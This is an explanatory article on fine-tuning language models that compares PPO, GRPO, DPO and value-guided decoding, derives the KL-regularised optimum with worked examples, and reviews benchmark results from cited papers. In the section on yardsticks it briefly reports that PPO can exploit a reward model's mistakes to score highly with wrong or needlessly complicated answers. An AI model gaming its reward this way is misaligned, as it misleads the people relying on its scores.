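# Policy-based and value-based fine-tuning of language models: PPO, DPO and Q-guided methods compared

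## The objective that all three families share

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. During pre-training, it learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text, so at this stage it imitates that text, including its errors. Developers often train it next on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. They then fine-tune it to produce responses that score well on some measure of quality, known in reinforcement learning as the reward.

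Three families of methods steer a language model towards responses with higher reward. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and its relatives sample responses from the model, score them, and change the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also changes the weights, but it fits them to a dataset of paired responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one. Guided decoding keeps the weights fixed and uses a second network, trained to predict future reward, to adjust the model's next-token probabilities during generation. PPO and DPO are policy-based methods, where the "policy" is the language model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token. Guided decoding is value-based because it uses a value function, which predicts future reward. The three families share little code, but they can all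 start from the same objective, which has an exact solution they can be compared against.

### Text generation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for moving from one state to the next, and rewards. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna et al., 2024) sets out the version for language models. The state is the prompt together with every token so far. The action is the next token, which the model picks from a fixed vocabulary. The transition appends that token to the text, and the episode ends when the model produces an end-of-sequence token.

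This transition is deterministic, because adding the same token to the same text always gives the same longer text. A robot's action, by contrast, can lead to different places if its wheels slip. The only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a guided-decoding paper, relies on this determinism for its central theorem. The property holds for a single reply to a single prompt. When a model calls tools or browses the web, other systems insert text that the model did not choose, so the next state is no longer certain.

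The reward usually arrives once, at the last token. Many researchers therefore treat the whole response as one action with one score, a set-up known as a contextual bandit. This description agrees with the token-by-token one provided that rewards do not shrink with delay. Standard reinforcement learning often multiplies later rewards by a discount factor below 1, but language-model training sets the factor to exactly 1. Lambert explains in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) that the reward scores the response as a whole, so discounting would weight tokens by their position for no good reason. The two descriptions still differ in how algorithms can assign credit. In the token view, each token can have its own estimate of how much it helped, whereas methods that take the bandit view usually give every token in a response the same credit.

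### Where the reward comes from

For qualities such as helpfulness nobody can write down a scoring rule, and people find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. Developers therefore collect comparisons and train a reward model, a network that gives a complete response a single number. The link between numbers and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂ with rewards r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂), it puts the probability that a person prefers the first at

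P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives about 73 per cent and a lead of 3 about 95 per cent. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual training recipe. The network starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer that outputs the score, and training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

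Only differences between rewards enter the formula. Scores of 3 and 2 predict the same choice as scores of 103 and 102, so a reward model has no natural zero, and its raw scores mean little across prompts. The formula also places all responses to a prompt on a single scale, which rules out circular preferences. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that the Bradley-Terry model comes from ranking players in games, and that it is unclear why it should work when each response is compared with so few others.

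Some tasks need no reward model. For example, a program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem and assign a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Lambert and his co-workers named this approach "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in 2024, while developing the open model Tülu 3, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made it popular soon after. The objective below works with rewards from either a reward model or a program.

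### The penalty and the exact optimum

A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. If the policy is trained to maximize the reward model's score without any constraint, it can drift away from such text and lose variety, in the extreme settling on a few high-scoring answers. Rafailov and colleagues give these reasons for penalizing the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, the frozen model from which fine-tuning starts. To estimate the divergence, one samples responses from the policy, subtracts each response's log probability under the reference model from its log probability under the policy, and averages the differences. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats.

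With π for the policy and π_ref for the reference model, the KL-regularised objective for a prompt x is

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average E runs over responses y sampled from π. The number β is a price: each nat of divergence costs β units of reward.

This objective has an exact maximum, and Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his course on post-training, goes through the derivation. First define a candidate policy

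π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logs and rearranging gives r(x, y) + β log π_ref(y | x) = β log π_opt(y | x) + β log Z(x). The left-hand side contains everything in J except the term −β log π(y | x), so substitution gives

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt).

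The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π_opt. The best policy is therefore π_opt, for which the objective equals β log Z(x). For any other policy, the objective is lower by β times that policy's KL divergence from π_opt.

The optimal policy gives each response its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Responses with equal reward keep their relative frequencies. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero however high its reward, so under this objective fine-tuning can only redistribute probability among responses the reference model could already produce.

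According to Lambert, the first paper to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models set a target KL divergence instead of a fixed β. A controller changed β by at most 2 per cent per update, raising it when the divergence was above the target and lowering it when it was below. Later practice moved to a small constant β, and several recipes of 2026 set β to zero, including those for the large models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Lambert's group measured the trade-off in TMax, a recipe for agents that use the command line. A small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the group dropped it. With β at zero, the formula for π_opt no longer applies, and all policies that reach the maximum reward are equally good under the objective. Only methods that keep the penalty therefore share the exact optimum, which is a limiting case for the others.

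### A worked example

Suppose that the reference model answers a certain question correctly with probability 0.2, that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and that β is 0.5. The multiplier for a correct answer is exp(1/0.5) = e², or about 7.39, and for a wrong answer exp(0) = 1. The normaliser is

Z = 0.2 × 7.39 + 0.8 × 1 ≈ 2.28,

so the optimal policy answers correctly with probability 1.478/2.278 ≈ 0.65. Its divergence from the reference is

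KL = 0.65 × ln(0.65/0.2) + 0.35 × ln(0.35/0.8) ≈ 0.47 nats,

and the objective is worth 0.65 − 0.5 × 0.47 ≈ 0.41. The general result gives the same figure, since β log Z = 0.5 × ln 2.28 ≈ 0.41.

The table compares this optimum with other policies. Each of them changes only the total probability of a correct answer and keeps the reference model's proportions among the correct answers and among the wrong ones. This gives the smallest KL divergence from the reference model for a given accuracy.

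| Chance of a correct answer | KL from the reference (nats) | Objective at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (the reference model) | 0 | 0.200 |
| 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.388 |
| 0.65 (the optimum) | 0.47 | 0.412 |
| 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.384 |
| 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.195 |

A policy that is always right scores slightly worse than no fine-tuning, because its KL divergence of 1.61 nats incurs a penalty of about 0.805, while its reward rises by only 0.80. The curve is flat near the optimum, so policies with accuracies of 0.5 and 0.8 score almost equally well. The optimal accuracy depends heavily on β. It is only 0.40 at β = 1 and exceeds 0.999 at β = 0.1.

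### Where the families part

The example has two outcomes, so Z has two terms. A real language model has a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token responses. That is too many to sum over, and the three families differ in how they avoid computing the sum.

PPO moves towards the optimum, π_opt, without ever computing it. It samples responses from the current model and, in small steps, makes tokens that did better than expected more likely. These steps aim to raise J, and the rearranged objective shows that raising J is the same as shrinking KL(π ‖ π_opt).

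DPO turns the formula round. Solved for the reward, it reads

r(x, y) = β log [π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

In the example, the first term is 0.5 × ln(0.65/0.2) ≈ 0.59 for a correct answer and 0.5 × ln(0.35/0.8) ≈ −0.41 for a wrong one. The difference is 1, which is the gap in reward. The unknown log Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Since the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference in reward, DPO can fit the policy directly to preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

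Guided decoding computes the formula token by token. At each step it multiplies the reference model's probability for each token by exp(Q/β), where Q estimates the regularised future reward after that token. It then has to normalise only over the vocabulary, so the main difficulty is learning Q.

Each method therefore has its own source of error. PPO may stop short of the optimum or follow noisy samples, DPO depends on what its preference pairs contain, and guided decoding depends on the accuracy of its value estimates. The shared formula does not determine which error is smallest in practice.

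### Four yardsticks

Experiments compare the methods on sample efficiency, stability, final reward and divergence from the reference model. All four can mislead.

Sample efficiency is the amount of data a method needs to reach a given level of performance, and it is hard to compare across the three families because they use different kinds of data. PPO with a reward model uses preference labels to train that model, then large numbers of rollouts (complete responses sampled during training), each of which requires a query to the reward model. Basic DPO uses only preference labels. Guided decoding needs rollouts and reward queries to train its value function. Lambert describes a Tülu 3 recipe with about a million preference pairs in one stage and about 10,000 prompts in the stage with verifiable rewards. This does not make the second stage a hundred times less work, because a model can answer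 one prompt many times and each answer needs a check.

Labels differ in how much information they provide. Lecture slides from Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* show that, under Bradley-Terry, the information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first response wins. One evenly matched pair therefore provides about as much information as five pairs in which the winner had a 95 per cent chance. A count of labels also leaves out computing time, which the RLHF Book puts at 147,000 GPU-hours for the reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1.

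Stability covers how much results vary across random seeds and settings, and whether runs collapse. A paper that reports one tuned run per method gives no evidence on either. A method may also be very steady because a heavy penalty keeps the model close to where it started. A changing KL divergence does not prove that a run is unstable. Lambert shows a healthy run without a penalty in which the divergence rises and then fluctuates while the reward climbs. Results on short tasks may not transfer to longer ones. In TMax, instabilities were absent below five assistant turns and grew beyond ten.

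Final reward can mean the reward model's score, a win rate judged by humans or an AI, or accuracy on a task. The reward model's score is the weakest evidence because training was designed to raise it. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) note that PPO can exploit a reward model's mistakes to get high scores for wrong or needlessly complicated answers. They also argue that DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit, can still shift probability towards responses that its data never covered.

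A judge's preferences do not always match scores on the objective. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on summarisation and dialogue. Their method did about as well as PPO on the regularised objective, yet an AI judge consistently preferred its responses. Task accuracy is harder to game, though it covers only what the checker tests. Any of the three measures alone favours the method with the lighter penalty. In the worked example, the policy that is always right has higher accuracy than the optimal policy (1.00 against 0.65) but scores lower on the objective (0.195 against 0.412). This is a good reason to report accuracy and KL together, as Zhou and colleagues do.

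A reported divergence depends on which model's text is averaged over and on whether it is measured per response or per token. The penalty averages over the new model's text, but some studies average over the original model's text instead. For the optimum in the example, the two figures are close, at 0.47 and 0.42 nats. For the policy that is always right, the first is 1.61 nats and the second is infinite, because that policy gives zero probability to wrong answers that the original model produces. Brown and colleagues note that the divergence of a whole response equals the expected sum of its per-token divergences, so 0.47 nats over a hundred tokens is an average of 0.0047 per token. A method that makes responses longer can therefore lower its per-token figure while its total rises.

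Small samples also make the estimate of the KL divergence noisy. In the example, a correct answer contributes +1.18 to the average and a wrong one −0.82, so no single response comes near the true value of 0.47. The divergence also doesn't show which behaviour changed. A model that began using bullet points in 65 per cent of its answers instead of 20 would also be 0.47 nats from its reference.

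## How PPO and its relatives change the weights

PPO is a policy-gradient algorithm. For each token in a sampled response, the gradient gives the direction to move the weights to raise that token's log probability. The algorithm multiplies this gradient by a number that measures how good the token was. If the number is negative, the update lowers the log probability instead. Policy-gradient algorithms differ mainly in how they compute that number and in how much they let the policy change on one batch of text.

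REINFORCE, the oldest of these algorithms, can scale each token's update by the reward itself. The resulting update is right on average but very noisy. If every response scores between 8 and 10, every sampled token gets a push upwards, and only the small differences between pushes carry information. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, so that only better-than-usual responses gain probability. Lambert shows why a baseline that does not depend on the chosen token leaves the average update unchanged. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to 1, so equal pushes on all of them, weighted by how often each token occurs, cancel out. A good baseline also reduces the noise. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. PPO takes its baseline from a second network, the critic, while its simpler relatives take theirs from other responses to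 the same prompt.

### One PPO iteration

Each iteration starts with a batch of prompts. The current policy writes a response to each prompt, and the training software stores the log probability of each token in the response. A reward model or a checking program then scores each complete response.

PPO implementations usually apply the KL penalty token by token. Each token receives a reward of −β log(π/π_ref), where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give it, and the last token also receives the score of the whole response. With β at 0.1, a token with probability 0.12 under the policy and 0.10 under the reference model receives a reward of −0.1 × ln 1.2 ≈ −0.018. If the policy's probability is 0.08 instead, the reward is about 0.022. The average penalty over text sampled from the policy is never negative.

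The critic then estimates, at each position t, the value V(s_t), which is the total reward still to come if the current policy finishes the response. Comparing neighbouring estimates gives the temporal-difference error

δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

where r_t is the reward for the token at position t and the value after the last token is zero. The error is positive when a token led to a better position than the critic had estimated. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the errors from position t onwards, with shrinking weights:

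A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the advantage estimate relies on the critic. At λ = 0, it uses only the change in the critic's estimate across a single token. This has little noise, but any error in the critic carries over directly to the advantage. At λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the reward received from t onwards minus V(s_t). Errors in the critic then no longer bias the update, but every later random choice in the response adds noise. A common default for language models is 0.95.

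Suppose a three-token response earns a reward of 1 at the end, with no KL penalty. The critic's values before the three tokens are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8.

| Token | Value before it | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | −0.10 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Third | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The critic's estimate fell from 0.5 to 0.4 after the first token, so at λ = 0 training makes that token less likely. At the higher values of λ, the correct final answer outweighs the drop, and training makes the token more likely.

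PPO now updates the policy, usually with several gradient steps on the same batch because fresh rollouts are expensive. After the first step the policy is no longer the one that wrote the text. PPO corrects for this with the ratio ρ, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when it was sampled. For each token it maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A),

where "clip" forces the ratio into the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and ε is often 0.2.

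If the second token in the table, which has an advantage of 0.59, had probability 0.10 when the policy sampled it, the ratio starts at 1 and the objective at 0.59. When the probability reaches 0.11, the ratio is 1.1, the objective is 0.65, and the gradient still increases the probability. At 0.13, the ratio is 1.3, the unclipped term is 1.3 × 0.59 ≈ 0.77, and the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.59 ≈ 0.71. PPO uses the smaller term, which is the clipped one. That term stays the same if the probability rises further, so this token stops contributing to the gradient.

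If the advantage is −0.59 and the ratio is still 1.3, the unclipped term is −0.77 and the clipped term is −0.71. PPO uses the smaller, unclipped term, so the gradient pushes the token's probability back down. Clipping therefore stops a token's update only when its probability has already moved far enough in the intended direction. The ratio can still leave the clipping range, because all tokens share the same weights and updates for other tokens can change this token's probability.

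The clip has no effect if training takes only one gradient step per batch, because the ratio is then always 1. According to Lambert, taking a single step is common for language models, though practice varies. The Tülu 3 recipe used four PPO updates per batch for its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models and one for its 405-billion-parameter model, where more would have risked making training unstable.

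Finally, the critic learns from the same rollouts. Its target at each position is the advantage plus the old value. In the example, with λ = 0.95, the targets are 0.96, 0.99 and 1.00. Training reduces the squared difference between the critic's predictions and these targets. The software then discards the batch and samples new responses from the updated policy.

A full PPO set-up holds four networks in memory:

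- the policy, which training updates
- the critic, also a large language model, which training updates too
- the reference model, which is frozen and supplies the KL penalty
- the reward model, which is frozen and scores the responses.

In reasoning training, a program that checks answers replaces the reward model, and if β is zero, the reference model can be dropped too. That leaves only the policy and the critic, so the critic accounts for about half of the memory used for weights.

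### Relatives without a critic

REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline (RLOO) samples several responses to each prompt. The baseline for each response is the average reward of the others. Because a response's own reward does not enter its baseline, the baseline does not bias the gradient estimate.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, also compares responses to the same prompt. It keeps PPO's clipped objective and replaces the critic with

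A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If four rollouts for a mathematics problem earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. GRPO therefore gives the correct response an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73 and each wrong one −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. (Some code uses the sample standard deviation, 0.5, which gives 1.5 and −0.5.) RLOO gives 1 and −0.33 for the same rewards. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage. GRPO usually adds the KL penalty to the loss, whereas PPO and RLOO subtract it from the reward.

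Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all responses get the same reward. In a group of 16, a correct response has an advantage of 3.87 if it is the only one, and 1 if eight are correct. Dr. GRPO, a variant from 2025, removes the division, and Lambert shows that its advantages equal RLOO's up to a constant factor. He is unsure whether this is an improvement, since the model may have the most to learn from a problem it solves once in 16 attempts.

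Without a critic, GRPO loses token-level credit assignment. If a 5,000-token solution goes wrong in one line of algebra, GRPO pushes down all 5,000 tokens equally, including the sound steps before the mistake. The method still works on average because sound steps also occur in correct solutions, where they gain probability, so over enough rollouts the useful tokens gain more than they lose. A good critic could reach the same result with fewer rollouts because it would show where the solution became less likely to succeed.

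In return, GRPO training needs one fewer large network and no longer depends on value estimates that must change whenever the policy does. Lambert adds that researchers have not yet settled on the best way to turn a language model into a value function, which GRPO does not need.

### Where training breaks

The critic's values predict how the current policy will finish a response, so each policy update makes them slightly out of date. Inaccurate values produce inaccurate advantages, which move the policy in directions the reward doesn't justify. When λ is below 1, the critic's predictions also enter its training targets, so errors can persist from one round to the next. Developers often give the critic a higher learning rate than the policy for this reason.

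A critic with badly chosen starting weights can ruin a training run in its first few steps. Many PPO recipes copied these weights from the reward model, since both networks read text and output a number. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) traced a failure to this practice in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with a long chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Accuracy fell as soon as training began, and the responses became much shorter, even though the checker scored only the final answer and gave no extra reward for short responses.

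A reward model learns to score complete responses and tends to give low scores to incomplete ones. When it was used as a critic, its values rose along the response simply because the text was getting closer to its end, so each token seemed to improve the response. These false gains added up most at the early positions, so training favoured early tokens over late ones, and the model stopped reasoning at length.

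Long responses cause a separate problem when the only reward comes at the end. Under GAE, the final reward has a direct weight of λ^k on a token k steps earlier. At λ = 0.95 and a distance of 100 tokens, the weight is about 0.006, and reasoning responses often run to thousands of tokens. Any other information about the outcome reaches early tokens only through the critic's intermediate values. This does no harm if the critic is accurate, but if it started out wrong, the reward that would correct it hardly reaches the early positions.

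GRPO and RLOO avoid all of these problems, but the model learns nothing from a group whose responses all earn the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. If a model solves a problem 20 per cent of the time, this happens in about 41 per cent of groups of four rollouts and about 17 per cent of groups of eight. At a success rate of 2 per cent, it happens in 85 per cent of groups of eight. Some recipes drop such groups from the batch, which keeps the update informative but wastes the computing time spent on generating them. PPO can still learn from a single response because it compares the reward with the critic's value, but its advantages also shrink towards zero as the critic learns that the model always fails on a prompt.

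### Repairs from 2024 to 2026

Xu and colleagues examined which implementation choices made PPO work on dialogue and programming tasks. Their study used Llama 2 and Code Llama, models from 2023, and is now mostly of historical interest, as it was done before long reasoning became the main use of reinforcement learning. They started from a basic PPO with a batch size of 64 and added three changes in turn. The first, advantage normalisation, subtracts the batch average from the advantages and divides by their standard deviation, so that the size of an update does not depend on the scale of the rewards. The second was a larger batch. The third was to update the reference model slowly, using a moving average of the policy's weights.

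On the easiest problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, the 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6 per cent within five attempts before reinforcement learning. Basic PPO cut this to 18.0 per cent. Normalisation brought it back to 38.1, the larger batch raised it to 42.3 and the moving reference to 44.4. On competition-level problems, the model solved 3.9 per cent before reinforcement learning, 1.1 with basic PPO, and 4.6, 7.5 and 9.1 with each successive change. The changes made little difference to dialogue, where the score from a separate reward model rose from 0.706 with basic PPO to 0.718 with all three.

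Xu and colleagues say the larger batch helped most. Normalisation produced the largest single gain on the easy problems, but it only undid the damage that basic PPO had caused. The moving reference model also changes the objective, because the penalty no longer measures the distance from the original model. The policy can end up far from that model if it changes slowly, and the exact optimum for a fixed reference model no longer describes where training should end.

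None of these changes addresses a critic that fails on long responses. Yuan and colleagues proposed two that do, in a method called value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). The first is value pretraining. Before reinforcement learning starts, they hold the policy fixed, sample responses from it and train the critic on the rewards those responses receive, so that the critic's initial predictions suit that policy. Pretraining for 100 steps led to a score of 30.1 per cent early in the main run, compared with 20.6 per cent for 50 steps and 25.1 per cent for 150.

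Their other change, decoupled GAE, uses two values of λ. The critic's targets use λ = 1, so the final reward reaches every position at full strength. The policy's advantages keep λ = 0.95 to limit noise. In tests with the critic's λ fixed at 1, the model scored 34.3 per cent at a policy λ of 0.9, 41.3 at 0.95, 41.9 at 0.99 and only 29.4 at 1, which supports using separate values.

These scores come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, plain PPO scored 5.6 per cent, GRPO 35.8 and VC-PPO 41.9. With about 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8 and GRPO 38.9. The paper's introduction reports an improvement over PPO from 5.6 to 49.0, but this compares PPO at the shorter limit with VC-PPO at the longer one. VC-PPO's gain over GRPO was confined to contest mathematics, which made up most of the training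 data. On graduate-level science questions, GRPO was slightly ahead, at 49.4 to 48.8, and on programming problems the two were almost level.

*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), by a largely overlapping team at ByteDance, extended this work. The method starts from the Qwen2.5 32-billion-parameter base model and makes seven changes to plain PPO. The complete method scored 60 per cent on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts per problem, while plain PPO scored 5 per cent. The table gives the score with each change removed in turn.

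| Change | What it does | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Value pretraining | Trains the critic on a fixed policy before the main run | 11 |
| Decoupled GAE | Uses λ = 1 for the critic and a lower λ for the policy | 33 |
| Length-adaptive λ | Raises the policy's λ for longer responses | 45 |
| Higher upper clip | Lets the ratio rise to 1.28 instead of 1.2 | 46 |
| Token-level loss | Gives every token in the batch equal weight | 53 |
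| Imitation term | Adds a small extra push towards correct responses | 54 |
| Group sampling | Takes 16 responses to each of 512 prompts instead of one to each of 8,192 | 55 |

The length-adaptive setting is λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × l), where l is the number of tokens in the response. This gives 0.8 for 100 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000, so the final reward reaches roughly the same share of a response whatever its length.

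The higher clip matters most for rare tokens. Under the usual limit, PPO stops raising the probability of a token that starts at 0.01 once it reaches 0.012, even if that token begins a better line of reasoning, while a token that starts at 0.9 can rise to 1. The token-level loss corrects an imbalance between long and short responses. If training first averages the loss within each response, a token in a 10,000-token response has a tenth of the weight of one in a 1,000-token response, so training does little to correct faults in long responses.

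Without value pretraining, the run collapsed much as plain PPO had. The seven drops add up to 123 points, but the total gain over plain PPO is only 55. The changes therefore depend on one another, and the table doesn't show how much each would improve the score alone.

*VAPO* also compares its score with 50 for DAPO, a 2025 refinement of GRPO that introduced the higher clip and the token-level loss. VAPO reached DAPO's score in 60 per cent as many gradient steps, and three repeated runs peaked at 60 to 61 without a crash, which is better evidence of stability than most papers in this field offer. The evidence that a critic raises the final score is weaker, because the DAPO figure is a previously published result, not a new run alongside VAPO. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, so a ten-point difference is three problems. A theoretical critique, *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations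 of VAPO* (2025), lists the accuracy of the value function and the choice of λ among the open questions to guide further work, but does not dispute the reported scores.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ReDiPPO*, offer a closer comparison, training three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters and using the same data, number of rollouts and tests for each method. Their "plain" PPO already includes value pretraining and the higher clip, so it differs from the version that collapsed in the earlier studies. They also set λ = 1 for both the policy and the critic. That setting had lowered VC-PPO's score by about 12 points, but their runs still improved on the starting models.

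One method adds a second critic that receives the correct final answer. An ordinary critic has to predict from a partial solution whether the result will be right, while the informed critic can also use the known answer to estimate whether the solution is heading towards it. The policy never receives that answer, and the developers discard both critics after training. The informed critic supplies the baseline for the advantages, and because this baseline does not depend on the token the policy chooses next, the extra information reduces noise in the update without biasing it.

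ReDiPPO keeps the ordinary critic for comparison. It gives a token up to twice its normal weight where the two critics disagree most, and as little as half where they agree. Disagreement seems to indicate difficulty, since 87 per cent of responses in the fifth with the least disagreement were correct, compared with 54 per cent in the fifth with the most. The reweighting changes how much each part of a response counts, so it does more than reduce noise.

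The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, over six mathematics benchmarks. GSPO is another variant of GRPO without a critic.

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | OLMo3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.99 | 71.48 | 30.31 |
| DAPO | 53.84 | 72.98 | 40.47 |
| GSPO | 54.46 | 73.15 | 38.65 |
| PPO | 53.66 | 72.71 | 39.51 |
| ReDiPPO | 56.03 | 73.90 | 41.13 |

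ReDiPPO beat PPO by 1.19 to 2.37 points, and the informed critic alone accounted for 0.58 to 1.11 of those points. Ordinary PPO, even with its repairs, finished slightly behind DAPO on all three models. This suggests that a well-prepared critic is not automatically better than group comparisons. It does not directly contradict the VAPO result, since these models are smaller and had already been extensively fine-tuned.

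The critics also add training time. On the two Qwen models, PPO took 27 and 21 per cent longer to train than DAPO, and ReDiPPO took 57 and 41 per cent longer. Zhang and colleagues matched the number of rollouts but not the computing time, so part of ReDiPPO's lead might disappear if DAPO could use the extra time. In its present form, ReDiPPO also needs a known answer for every training problem, which rules out most dialogue and writing tasks.

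### What recipes use in 2026

Policy gradients are still widely used in 2026, and much of the published work builds on GRPO. DeepSeek used it for its V3 and R1 models, and Lambert says it has been hugely popular since reasoning models appeared. PPO with a critic is now used mainly in research such as the studies above, although Yuan and colleagues reported in 2025 that ByteDance had also applied VC-PPO to an internal model.

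Recent changes to these algorithms have more to do with a mismatch between two programs than with advantages. Large training systems generate text with one program and compute gradients with another. Even when both use identical weights, small numerical differences give the same token slightly different probabilities in each. The programs may also hold different versions of the weights, because waiting for every long response to finish would leave processors idle. Over thousands of tokens, the differences accumulate and can destabilise training, particularly in mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their weights for each token.

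GSPO computes one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of its token ratios, so that a single odd token cannot dominate an update. This average stays so close to 1 that the clip range has to be tiny. Zhang and colleagues set it to 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above, compared with 0.2 and 0.28 for PPO. CISPO, from the Chinese developer MiniMax, keeps token ratios but limits them only as weights on the update, so every token still contributes to the gradient. Most large open-source training frameworks have also adopted truncated importance sampling. This method multiplies each token's update by the ratio between the token's probabilities in the two programs and caps that ratio, at 2 in one widely used framework.

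Score centring, which Marek and Ryabinin proposed in 2026, addresses a bias that arises from the same mismatch. A baseline is harmless only because equal pushes on all tokens cancel out, and they cancel exactly only if the text comes from the policy being trained. When another version of the model wrote the text, a small push remains that is unrelated to which tokens were good. Score centring calculates this remainder and subtracts it.

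Lambert reports that many leading laboratories quietly use score centring, but he does not name them. If he is right, these laboratories still use policy gradients, but it is unclear whether they train a critic. The published evidence is clearer for open-weight models, and it favours methods that compare responses within a group.

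## How DPO learns from preference pairs

DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, each with a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. Its loss function compares the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the two responses.

### From the optimum to the loss

The optimal-policy formula, solved for the reward, gives each response a reward of β log [π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] plus β log Z(x), and the second term cancels in the difference between two responses to the same prompt. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry model gives

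P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(β log [π_opt(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_opt(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]).

DPO puts the trainable policy π in the place of π_opt and adjusts its weights until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. With m for the expression inside σ, now computed from π, the loss is

L_DPO(π) = −E[log σ(m)],

where E averages over the pairs in the dataset. The quantity m is the margin, and β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] is the implicit reward of a response. The formula is the ordinary loss for training a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of a network's score.

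Rafailov and colleagues prove that this substitution loses no generality in principle. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt predict the same choices and have the same optimal policy. Under mild assumptions, every such family of equivalent rewards contains one that can be written as an implicit reward.

The gradient of the loss is

∇L_DPO = −β E[σ(−m) · (∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x))].

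Training moves the parameters against this gradient, so each pair pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down. The factor σ(−m) scales this push. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. A pair with a margin of 3 has a weight of about 0.05, while one with a margin of −3 has a weight of about 0.95. Training therefore concentrates on pairs with negative margins, which the implicit reward ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

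### How the labels set the optimum

The earlier example had a reference model that answers correctly with probability 0.2, a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a β of 0.5. Treat the correct and the wrong answer as two single responses, and let p be the policy's probability of the correct one. The margin in favour of the correct answer is

m = 0.5 × [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(0.2/0.8)].

Suppose labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. With a reward gap of 1, the correct answer wins a comparison with probability σ(1), or about 0.73. Over many such labels, the loss is lowest when the predicted win rate equals the actual one, so σ(m) = σ(1) and m = 1. Solving for p gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = 2 − 1.39 = 0.61, so p ≈ 0.65. This is the same optimum that the KL-regularised objective gave directly.

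Now suppose the correct answer wins every time, as it would if a checking program supplied the labels. The loss then keeps falling as m grows, with no minimum at any finite margin, so p moves towards 1. A larger β slows this but does not stop it. At a margin of 3, p is 0.99 when β = 0.5 and 0.83 when β = 1.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) identified this problem and pointed out that it also arises when people disagree but the dataset is small. If 80 per cent of people prefer one response, three labels will all favour it about half the time, and many datasets have only one label per pair.

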